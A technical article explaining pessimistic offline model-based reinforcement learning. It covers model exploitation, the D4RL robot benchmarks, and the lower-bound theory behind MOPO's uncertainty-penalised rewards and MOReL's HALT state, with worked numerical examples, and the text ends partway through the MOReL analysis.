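# Pessimistic offline model-based reinforcement learning with uncertainty penalties

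## Learning a policy from logged data inside a learned model

Pessimistic offline model-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a decision-making system from records of past behaviour. The methods are offline because the learner uses a fixed dataset and never acts in the real environment during training. They are model-based because the learner first fits a simulator to the data and then practises inside it. They are pessimistic because they choose a policy using a deliberately low estimate of how well it will do, lowest where the data are thinnest. They are appealing because many fields hold large logs of decisions and outcomes but cannot let a partially trained system experiment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the dataset holds the treatment histories of real patients, the actions are the ones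 their physicians selected, and a partially trained policy cannot be tried on a patient.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward function r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities, the action is a set of torques, and the reward is mostly forward speed. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less, and training aims to maximise the expected value of that sum:

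J(π) = E[r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …]

With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns one point at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Therefore, 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures how many steps ahead matter.

The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

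where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. Algorithms turn this equation into a training rule. They compute the right-hand side from the current estimate of Q and move the left-hand side towards it. This is bootstrapping, updating one value estimate from another instead of from an observed return. If the reward is 1 and the current guess for the next state and action is 50, the new target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, and any error in the 50 passes almost undiminished into the target. An actor-critic algorithm trains a Q-function (the critic) in this way and adjusts a policy (the actor) towards actions that the critic scores highly. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the version that recurs throughout this literature, also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

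### What changes when the data are fixed

In the offline setting, the learner receives a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) collected by a behaviour policy, which may be a mixture of several policies. The goal is to maximise return in the real environment. Levine and colleagues describe this as a problem of answering counterfactual questions, because a policy must act differently from the logged behaviour to outperform it, and the learner has to predict the consequences without trying those actions.

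The central difficulty is distribution shift, which occurs when a learned function is used on inputs unlike its training data. *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the policy affects which states and actions are visited, but not the MDP's transition probabilities. A model that is accurate on average over the states and actions the behaviour policy visits may be badly wrong on those the new policy visits.

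Small errors can also compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from imitation learning. Suppose a policy learns from correct action labels and errs with probability ε on states like those in its training data. Over H steps, the best general bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where its error rate may be higher. If the learner can also obtain labels for the states that its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. Leaving constants aside, for an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes in the first case and one in the second.

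Bootstrapping adds a further problem because the Bellman target requires a value for the new policy's next action, and the dataset may contain nothing like that action. If the critic overestimates the action's value, the policy shifts towards it and the error enters the next round of targets. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that trained SAC on fixed data from a simulated running robot. The real return rose and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting.

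### The base procedure: MBPO

A dynamics model, which learns to predict the next state and often the reward, avoids part of this difficulty. It trains by ordinary supervised learning on recorded outcomes, without bootstrapping, and can then generate transitions for actions that are not in the log. Most of the pessimistic methods modify model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced for online learning. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a fixed dataset.

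1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the dataset. Janner and colleagues use seven neural networks. Given a state and an action, network i outputs a Gaussian distribution N(μᵢ, Σᵢ) over the next state and reward, with a separate variance for each coordinate, and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded outcomes.
2. Generate rollouts. The algorithm draws a starting state from the dataset, lets the current policy choose an action, picks one network at random, and samples the next state and reward from its Gaussian. It repeats this for h steps, the rollout length, and stores the imagined transitions in a separate buffer.
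3. Draw training batches from the real and the imagined transitions together.
4. Update the critic and the policy on these batches with SAC, then return to step 2 with the updated policy.

The original online algorithm also runs the policy in the real environment, adds the new transitions to the dataset, and refits the models. Offline learning omits these steps, so the algorithm gets no new data that could reveal the models' mistakes.

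Janner and colleagues call their networks a "bootstrap ensemble", after the statistical practice of training each member on a resampled copy of the data. The term is unrelated to bootstrapping value estimates. Levine and colleagues report that researchers commonly skip the resampling and rely on different starting weights, which gives uncertainty estimates of similar quality.

Rollouts are short because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors accumulate. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues got the best results by gradually lengthening rollouts from 1 step to 15. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Short rollouts can be used on long tasks because they start from dataset states,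 so a five-step rollout can begin deep inside a logged episode. The critic has to estimate the rewards after the rollout ends.

Janner and colleagues also prove a lower bound on real return. For full-length rollouts it reads

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − [2γ r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)]

Here Ĵ(π) is the return inside the model and r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_m bounds the model's average error on the data, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. ε_π bounds the same distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1, a policy identical to the behaviour policy, and a model error of only 0.01, the bracket comes to 198, although no return can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. Read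 literally, their corresponding bound for short rollouts implies that the model should not be used at all. They base their case for using the model on measurements, in which models trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble of Gaussian models represents uncertainty in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself: after a million throws of a fair die, the next throw is as unpredictable as ever. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, as with a die of unknown bias after two throws, and more observations reduce it. In MBPO each network's predicted variance is meant to capture the aleatoric part. Disagreement between networks reflects the epistemic part, because networks fitted to the same data tend to agree where there are many examples and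 can diverge where there are few. For one coordinate of the prediction and N networks, the total variance splits accordingly:

total variance = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the predicted means. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic. The split is imperfect in practice, since far from the data a network's σᵢ² is itself an extrapolation.

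The difference matters for pessimism because a policy can exploit the model's errors. A confident prediction in a region without data may be false, whereas a wide spread of outcomes that the model predicts correctly contains no error to exploit. MBPO samples among its networks, so their disagreement adds noise to the rollouts, but it does not penalize the policy for going where the networks disagree.

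### Model exploitation

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the learned model because of the model's errors and then fails in the real environment. The model's estimate of a policy's return is Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π), where J(π) is the true return and e(π) is the error. Maximising Ĵ creates a selection effect, because it favours policies with a large positive error as much as policies with a high true return. If 100 policies all have a true return of 50, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, the top-ranked policy will typically have an estimated return of about 75, of which about 25 is error.

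The problem in this example is worse in policy training, which searches a vastly larger set of policies. Model errors also tend to be largest where data are scarce, and a policy can learn to visit those regions. For example, if the logged data never show the robot leaning far forward and the model wrongly predicts that leaning produces speed instead of a fall, optimisation will favour policies that lean. If the model instead underestimates a good action, the policy avoids it and only misses an opportunity.

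Online learning tends to correct errors of the first kind. If the policy makes a robot lean and it falls, the fall becomes part of the data used to train the next model. Yu and colleagues point out that offline learning gets no additional data to correct mistakes in the learned dynamics. Further optimising the policy against the same model can then make its real performance worse. *RENEW* (2026) still describes model exploitation as the direct form that distribution shift takes in model-based offline methods.

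Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown how bad the outcome can be. They analyse the plainest approach, which fits a model to a batch of data and computes a good policy π̂ for that model. Their setting uses costs, so lower is better. For any comparison policy π′,

cost(π̂) ≤ cost(π′) + ε_oc + ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] · K · ε_prd

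where ε_oc is the shortfall from imperfect planning, ε_prd is the model's average prediction error on the data distribution, and K is a constant that grows with the horizon. The coefficient c(π) is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π visits a pair and how often the data distribution does. It is a measure of poor coverage. Some dependence on c(π′) is unavoidable, because no learner can hope to match a policy that spends its time where the data are nearly silent. The damage comes from c(π̂). Nobody knows π̂ before planning, and the planner is drawn towards rarely sampled regions whose cost the model underestimates. If the data come from running one base policy, c(π̂) has no upper limit and π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than that base policy.

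More data of the same kind may not help. It reduces sampling error, but if no model in the chosen class fits the environment exactly, some prediction error remains and is multiplied by c(π̂). Ross and Bagnell address this by collecting more data with each newly planned policy, which is not possible in the offline setting. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cites their result as the failure that pessimism should prevent.

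This is a worst case, and in experiments exploitation varies in severity. On Hopper, Janner and colleagues found that returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated when rollouts were short, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. However, their models kept receiving new data, so these results are less relevant to offline learning. Yu and colleagues ran MBPO on fixed datasets with no safeguard and found that it substantially outperformed SAC on two offline tasks. A learned model can therefore be useful offline even without pessimism, and the case for a penalty depends on how much it adds. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) presents MOPO, MOReL and COMBO as ways to contain the remaining problem.

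### The D4RL benchmark

Most comparisons between these methods use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulators for offline reinforcement learning. A method trains on a fixed dataset, and the simulator then measures the finished policy's return. The most relevant tasks here use three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a flat running figure with a front and a back leg. According to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each robot must run as fast as possible without falling, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Recent work such as *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still uses these robots.

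Each robot comes with several datasets that differ in the quality and variety of the behaviour. The sizes below are from the original release.

| Dataset | How Fu and colleagues produced it | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | Ran a randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| medium | Stopped SAC training early and ran the resulting policy | 1 million |
| medium-replay | Kept everything SAC had collected up to the medium level | Hopper 200,920; HalfCheetah 101,000; Walker2d 100,930 |
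| medium-expert | Mixed expert and suboptimal data in equal amounts | 2 million |

The medium policy reaches roughly a third of expert performance. Its dataset is narrow because one policy produced all of it. The medium-replay dataset is smaller but contains data from many successive policies.

Raw returns differ greatly between robots, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

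A normalised score of 0 matches the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and 100 matches that of an expert, which for these robots is a SAC agent. On Hopper, the expert's return is 3,234.3. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had a return of 923.5 after training on the medium dataset, a score of 29.0. These figures imply a random return of about −20. Scores can exceed 100, and cloning on Hopper's medium-expert data reached 111.9, with a return of 3,621.2. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that all datasets for one robot share the same two reference returns. A score of 50 on Hopper therefore means the same return whichever dataset the policy learned from.

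Before D4RL, researchers had chosen their algorithms' settings by testing policies in the simulator. A truly offline user cannot do this, so the results looked better than they would be in practice. Fu and colleagues therefore designated HalfCheetah and Walker2d for tuning, and reserved Hopper and Ant, a four-legged robot, for evaluation with the settings unchanged. They also list randomness in the environment among the properties that D4RL does not explore in depth, so good scores on it are weak evidence that a method can tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

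## Subtracting estimated model error from the reward: MOPO

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimisation, runs MBPO on a fixed dataset. Its main change is to lower each imagined reward by an amount that grows with the dynamics model's estimated error at that state and action. Yu and colleagues derive this penalty from a lower bound on the real return. If the bound holds, a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its return in the model under the lowered rewards.

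The strategy of maximising a lower bound comes from online learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, bounded the real return from below by the return in the model minus a discrepancy term, and improved the policy and the model together against that bound. Their bound only had to hold for policies close to the one that had last collected data, because each round brought new data. They thought a bound valid for every policy and every model would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to build. MOPO gets no new data, so it needs such a global bound. It obtains one by assuming a trustworthy estimate of the model's error, and most of the difficulty is in satisfying that assumption.

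### From model error to lost return

Let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s when a policy π runs in the real environment. Let T be the real transition probabilities and T̂ the learned ones. The cost of a wrong prediction is the value gap

G(s,a) = E_T̂[V(s′)] − E_T[V(s′)]

where the subscript shows which probabilities generate the next state s′. Suppose the model predicts that a leaning robot stays upright, in a state worth 60, when in fact it falls into a state worth 5. The gap is 55. If the model predicts a wrong state that happens to be worth as much as the right one, the gap is zero.

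The telescoping lemma, which Yu and colleagues adapt from Luo and colleagues, adds up these gaps:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ ρ(s,a) G(s,a)

As before, J(π) is the real return and Ĵ(π) is the return in the model. The weight ρ(s,a) is the expected number of visits to the pair (s,a) when π runs in the model, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ).

To prove the lemma, let W_j be the expected return when the model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates all later ones. Then W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the model return as j grows, so Ĵ(π) − J(π) is the sum of the differences W_{j+1} − W_j. Both W_j and W_{j+1} use the model for the first j transitions and the real environment after transition j+1, so they differ only in that one transition. Their difference is therefore γ^{j+1} times the expected value gap at the state and action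 reached after j steps in the model. Summing over j gives the lemma.

The lemma is an exact identity. The algorithm can generate as many of its visits as it likes, because they occur in the model, but the value function is that of the real environment and is unknown. Luo and colleagues also derive a bound that uses the model's value function and visits in the real environment. They point out that optimising this bound directly would require new real samples for every candidate policy, which is impossible offline.

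Moving the gap to the other side gives

J(π) = Σ ρ(s,a) [r(s,a) − γG(s,a)] ≥ Σ ρ(s,a) [r(s,a) − γ|G(s,a)|]

The inequality is already loose where the model underestimates the next state's value. There, G is negative and the exact correction would raise the reward, but the absolute value lowers it, so the bound treats every error as an overestimate.

### Replacing the value gap with a distance

G cannot be computed because V is unknown. Yu and colleagues replace it with an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between the learned and real dynamics. This metric is the largest difference between a function's expected values under two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. If V is c times some function in the class, then |G(s,a)| is at most c times the distance between T̂(s,a) and T(s,a). The assumption required about V therefore depends on the class.

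One option is total variation distance, which requires only bounded rewards. If no reward exceeds r_max, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), which becomes the constant c. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, c is 10. If the model puts 10% of its probability on the wrong next states, the value gap is at most 1.

The exact constant depends on conventions, which rescale the penalty without changing its form. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) bounds a gap of this kind by half the function's range times the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Total variation on a scale from 0 to 1 is half the L1 distance, so c = r_max/(1 − γ) is right for rewards between 0 and r_max. Yu and colleagues also allow rewards down to −r_max, which doubles the range and strictly requires twice the constant. *Reward-Free Curricula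 for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has an additional factor of 2 even for rewards between 0 and 1.

The other main option is Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It requires V to be Lipschitz, meaning that the values of two states differ by at most a constant L_v times the distance between them. In this case, c is L_v. When the model and the environment are both deterministic, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because bounded rewards are a mild assumption, whereas the Lipschitz condition is generally impossible to verify. Luo and colleagues call the Lipschitz condition a strong assumption that not every real environment satisfies. For example, when a one-legged robot is about to lose its balance, a tiny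 difference in angle may determine whether it falls or keeps running for a long time.

However, total variation works poorly for predictions that are close but not exact. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates this with an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁ and a model that adds or subtracts c₂. As c₂ approaches c₁, the Wasserstein distance shrinks, but total variation stays the same until the two numbers are equal.

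Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the D4RL robots have deterministic dynamics. The real next state is therefore a single point, while the model predicts a Gaussian distribution. The total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, however good the prediction. A correct error estimate in this metric would equal 1 at every state and action, so the penalty would be constant and could not show where the model is reliable. On these tasks only the Wasserstein version can distinguish good predictions from bad ones, and it depends on an unknown constant. Lu and colleagues therefore judge uncertainty estimates by how well they match the squared distance between the predicted and the true next state.

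### The penalised reward and the lower bound

Yu and colleagues define an admissible error estimator as a function u(s,a) that is at least as large as the distance between T̂(s,a) and T(s,a) for every state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls such a function an error oracle. Given one, the penalised reward is

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), with λ = γc

The learned dynamics together with this reward form MOPO's pessimistic MDP. Let J̃(π) be the return in it. Since γ|G(s,a)| ≤ λu(s,a) everywhere, the earlier inequality gives

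J(π) ≥ Σ ρ(s,a) [r(s,a) − λu(s,a)] = J̃(π)

for every policy. MOPO in its theoretical form then runs any reinforcement learning algorithm in the pessimistic MDP until it finds the policy π̂ with the highest J̃.

The penalty applies at each step and has no cut-off, so a policy may pass through a poorly modelled state if the later reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the weight is λ = 9, so a single step with u = 0.2 reduces the reward by 1.8. The policy will take that step if the states beyond it are worth at least 1.8 more than the alternative, after discounting. Yu and colleagues regard this as a possible advantage over ending the episode as soon as uncertainty is high, because the policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states.

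### What Theorem 4.4 guarantees

A lower bound on its own says little about quality, since minus infinity is also a lower bound. Theorem 4.4 of Yu and colleagues compares the learned policy with every alternative. Let

ε_u(π) = Σ ρ(s,a) u(s,a)

be the total discounted error estimate along the path that π takes in the model. Then

J(π̂) ≥ sup over π of {J(π) − 2λε_u(π)}

The proof takes four steps, for any policy π:

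1. J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂), because penalised return is a lower bound on real return.
2. J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π), because π̂ maximises penalised return.
3. J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λε_u(π), by the definition of the penalised reward.
4. Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − λε_u(π), because the telescoping lemma limits the model's error in both directions.

The term λε_u(π) appears twice because the model may underestimate a good policy's return by that much, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again.

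If π is the behaviour policy, the guarantee is that π̂ should do at least about as well as π, because the model was trained on π's own transitions and its errors along π's path should be small. Yu and colleagues argue informally that these errors are small but do not prove it. If π is the optimal policy π*, π̂ falls short of the best possible return by at most 2λε_u(π*). This result is strong if the dataset covers what an optimal policy would do, but weak if the optimal policy would have to pass through states where the model is uncertain. With a perfect dynamics model and u = 0, the method recovers the optimal policy.

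Suppose we compare π̂ only with policies whose total error estimate is at most δ. A larger δ allows better policies into the comparison but loosens the guarantee, which subtracts 2λδ. The user does not have to choose δ, since the theorem holds for all values at once.

The worst feature of the Ross and Bagnell bound is that it depends on how far the learned policy strays from the data. Theorem 4.4 removes this dependence, because its error term involves only the comparison policy π. The penalty already lowers the reward of π̂ where the model is uncertain, so the planner cannot gain from a region where the model is wrong, provided that u is large enough there.

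The bound is still loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and u = 0.01 everywhere, λ is 99 and ε_u(π) is 1, so the theorem subtracts 198, the same uninformative amount as the MBPO bound at that model error. MOPO's analysis assigns the error to particular states and actions, which lets the policy avoid them, but it does not shrink the worst case. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper accepted the theory as correct but called the bound very loose, because it allows for every possible value function instead of the one that matters.

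### Two plans and the weight between them

The value of λ can change which plan MOPO chooses. Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that c = 10 and λ = 9. In the model, a safe plan earns 0.5 at every step with an error estimate of 0.01, and a risky plan earns 0.9 at every step with an error estimate of 0.1. Without a penalty, the risky plan has the higher return, 9 compared with 5. With λ = 9, the safe plan's reward falls to 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41 per step and the risky plan's to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The penalised returns are 4.1 and 0, so MOPO chooses the safe plan.

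| Penalty weight λ | Safe plan, penalised reward | Risky plan, penalised reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Risky |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.80 | Risky |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.50 | Risky |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Safe |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.00 | Safe |

The choice flips at λ ≈ 4.4, where 0.5 − 0.01λ equals 0.9 − 0.1λ. The data, the model and the error estimates are the same in every row, so the change in policy comes only from the weight λ.

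It is also doubtful whether λ = 9 picks the right plan. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, calculate the largest value error that a given model error can produce. The simulation lemma is a standard bound that, like MOPO's, grows in proportion to the model error. In their worst case, the policy has a small probability u at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. A plan with reward r per step in the model then has a real return of r/(1 − γ(1 − u)), which is about 4.59 for the safe plan and 4.74 for the risky one. The risky plan is therefore slightly better even under the worst dynamics that the error estimates allow, although its penalised return is 0.

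The discrepancy arises because the penalty counts each fall as a loss of 10, the highest return any policy could have. In this worst case, a policy following the risky plan can lose only 4.74. Lobel and Parr attribute the bound's looseness to the usual recursive proof, which lets the model misplace more probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. Their formula assumes a single error limit for all states, so it does not directly give a better penalty for each state and action. But it shows that a valid lower bound can rank two policies in the wrong order, so a weight smaller than γc may give a better policy even when u is a good error estimate.

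### The algorithm that Yu and colleagues ran

The practical algorithm keeps the form of the penalised reward and replaces its contents. Yu and colleagues train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest prediction error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Rollouts proceed as in MBPO, but before storing an imagined transition the algorithm computes

r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λ maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of network i's predicted spread Σᵢ. Yu and colleagues describe u as the maximum standard deviation of the learned models, and they take the maximum over the ensemble to be more conservative. SAC then trains on batches of 256 transitions, 5% of them real and the rest imagined.

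The MOPO paper states that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". An admissible estimator must never fall below the distance between the learned and the real dynamics. The predicted spread is larger than that distance where the model correctly predicts real randomness, which leaves the lower bound intact, but it is too small where the networks make wrong predictions with little spread, which breaks the bound.

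Lu and colleagues label the estimator "Max Aleatoric" because it uses only the networks' predicted variances, not the disagreement between their means. Yu and colleagues had intended it to capture both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, relying on the ensemble for the epistemic part. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that researchers have interpreted such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both, and gives MOPO as the example of the aleatoric reading. The NeurIPS referee who criticised the loose bound objected that epistemic uncertainty is more important here, and added that the true aleatoric uncertainty should be zero in deterministic simulators.

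In a deterministic simulator, the predicted variance can still indicate model error to some extent. A Gaussian fits its data best when its variance equals the average squared prediction error, so if the environment has no noise, the learned variance reflects the network's own errors on similar training examples. Far from those examples, the network is extrapolating, and only experiments can show whether the variance rises there. Lu and colleagues later found that it correlated with real prediction error, though imperfectly.

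The estimator also differs from the value gap at the start of the derivation. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places MOPO among the methods that penalise uncertainty about the next state rather than uncertainty about the value target computed from it. If the uncertainty is about a joint velocity that has no effect on future reward, the value gap is close to zero, but MOPO still lowers the reward.

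### Why the bound does not cover it

The formula λ = γc no longer gives the right weight once the predicted standard deviation replaces u. With total variation, u is a number between 0 and 1, while a standard deviation has the units of the state. With Wasserstein distance, the units agree, but the formula depends on the unknown Lipschitz constant. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user choose λ. They advise a larger value if the estimator understates the true error and a smaller one if it overstates it. Their search on D4RL led to values between 0.5 and 5.

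A well-chosen weight can correct an estimator that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but not one that is wrong in particular places. In the two-plan example, suppose the estimator gives the risky plan an error of 0.04 instead of the true 0.1. At λ = 9 the plan's penalised reward is 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54, which beats the safe plan's 0.41. Its penalised return, which is meant to be a lower bound on the real return, is 5.4, but the real return would be only 4.74 under the worst dynamics that Lobel and Parr describe. Raising λ would fix this case, but it would also penalise every other state more heavily, and where the estimator is close to zero no practical weight would be enough.

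Penalties backed by proofs exist for problems with finitely many states and actions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that computes the penalty from a variance estimate and the number of times each state-action pair occurs in the dataset. Rarely visited pairs receive large penalties. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so simple counts are of little use.

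*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the MOPO paper gives no specific penalty that is provably correct, and outlines what such a penalty would require. For state-action pairs outside the data, it would have to be on the order of the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, a single unfamiliar action would incur a penalty of about 10. This would keep the policy almost entirely within the dataset, whereas Yu and colleagues designed MOPO to leave the dataset when the expected gain justifies the risk.

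The learned reward creates another gap. The telescoping lemma assumes that the model and the real environment share the same reward function, but the algorithm predicts the reward along with the next state. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as an additional coordinate of the state, so that u must bound the error in both. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, instead add an explicit term for it. Their method, GORMPO, penalises imagined transitions that have a low probability density under a generative model of the dataset. Their lower bound is

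J(π) ≥ J̃(π) − [γc ε_approx + λ ε_density + ε_reward]/(1 − γ)

where ε_reward is the largest error in the predicted reward, ε_density the largest error in the estimated log density, and ε_approx the part of the dynamics error that the density penalty fails to capture. A reward error of 0.01 costs only 1 point of return at γ = 0.99. A remaining dynamics error of 0.01 costs 99 points, on a scale where the maximum return is 100.

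This bound explicitly includes the estimator's imperfections, but it still assumes an unverified relationship between density and model error. That relationship involves a constant that depends on the model class and the smoothness of the real dynamics, and λ is proportional to this constant. In their benchmark experiments, Tumay and colleagues tune λ with 100 episodes in the simulator instead of estimating the constant. A truly offline user would not have those episodes.

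MOPO also departs from the theorem in other ways. The theorem concerns complete runs from the task's starting states, while the algorithm starts its rollouts at states in the dataset and, on D4RL, stops them after one or five steps. The bound has no term for errors in the critic's estimate of the return after a rollout stops. The real transitions in each training batch keep their full rewards, so SAC does not optimise the penalised return alone. SAC also may not find the best policy, which step 2 of the proof requires. In two tasks that Yu and colleagues built to test generalisation, the rollouts used random actions instead of the policy's because this worked better.

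For these reasons, the lower bound does not cover the algorithm as implemented. Lu and colleagues describe offline model-based methods as showing a "breakdown between theory and practice". The NeurIPS referees made the same criticism of MOPO. The meta-review of Yu and colleagues' paper named the gap between the theoretical results and the implementation as the most important limitation, but recommended acceptance because of the experimental results and the novelty of the theory. The referee who had raised the point about deterministic simulators suggested that MOPO outperformed MBPO either because something other than the stated theory was helping or because the benchmarks were a poor test of offline learning.

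In an ablation, Yu and colleagues compared the practical penalty with a penalty that used the model's true prediction error and with no penalty. In one generalisation task, the data show HalfCheetah running and the new reward also favours jumping. The practical penalty gave an average return of 4,017 there, close to the 3,819 from the true-error penalty. Without a penalty, the average was −981, with very large variation between runs. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the average return was about 6,400 with or without the practical penalty, and 6,984 with the true-error penalty.

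## Ending imagined episodes where the model is unreliable: MOReL

MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) appeared at about the same time as MOPO. Whereas MOPO keeps every imagined transition and lowers its reward, MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. Known pairs keep their full reward, while an unknown pair effectively ends the episode with a large penalty.

### Known pairs, unknown pairs and HALT

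MOReL (Kidambi et al.) also starts by fitting a dynamics model to the dataset. It then uses an unknown state-action detector to label each pair (s,a). In the theory, a pair is labelled known if the data are enough to guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and real next-state distributions is at most α, and unknown otherwise. A pair may therefore be labelled unknown even if the model predicts it well. A known pair need not appear in the dataset, because the model may generalise reliably from similar examples.

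The pessimistic MDP adds an artificial state called HALT and follows three rules:

- After a known pair, the learned model generates the next state and the reward is the usual one.
- After an unknown pair, the next state is always HALT.
- HALT leads only to itself and gives a reward of −κ at every step.

The analysis assumes that rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and sets κ = R_max. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, staying in HALT forever gives a return of −100, the lowest possible. Finally, MOReL runs a planning algorithm in this altered MDP, optionally starting from a policy that imitates the logged behaviour.

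Earlier algorithms for online learning, such as E³ and R-MAX, also divided states into known and unknown, but not for pessimism. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward from the data.

### A bound in both directions

J(π) is again a policy's real return, and J̃(π) is now its return in MOReL's pessimistic MDP. Let d₀ be the total variation distance between the real distribution of starting states and the one estimated from the data. Let T be the step at which π, running in the real environment, first reaches an unknown pair, with T infinite if it never does. Theorem 1 of Kidambi and colleagues limits the difference between the two returns on both sides:

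J̃(π) ≤ J(π) + A

J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − A − [2R_max/(1 − γ)] E[γᵀ]

where A = [2R_max/(1 − γ)] d₀ + [2γR_max/(1 − γ)²] α

The upper inequality protects against model exploitation, because a policy's return in the pessimistic MDP can exceed its true return by at most A. The lower inequality limits how far a good policy's return in the pessimistic MDP can fall below its true return. Only the lower inequality includes the term with E[γᵀ], since going to HALT can never raise a return.

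The proof introduces an intermediate MDP that has the HALT rule but uses the real dynamics for known pairs. A policy behaves identically in this MDP and in the real environment until step T. After that, the returns differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), discounted by γᵀ. The proof then compares the intermediate MDP with the learned one by running the same policy in both, with the runs sharing outcomes as often as the two distributions allow. At each known pair the runs separate with probability at most α, so the probability that they have separated by step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ ≤ αt. Separated runs differ in reward by at most 2R_max per step. Summing 2R_max · αt · γᵗ over all steps gives the α term, and the mismatch in starting states gives the d₀ term.

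With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the α term is 198. Returns range from −100 to 100, a span of 200, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. It is this loose partly because it replaces the probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ with αt, which exceeds 1 after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr criticised the usual simulation lemma for the same reason. Keeping the exact expression reduces the term to 99.5, which is still about half the range. With d₀ = 0.01, the starting-state term is only 2.

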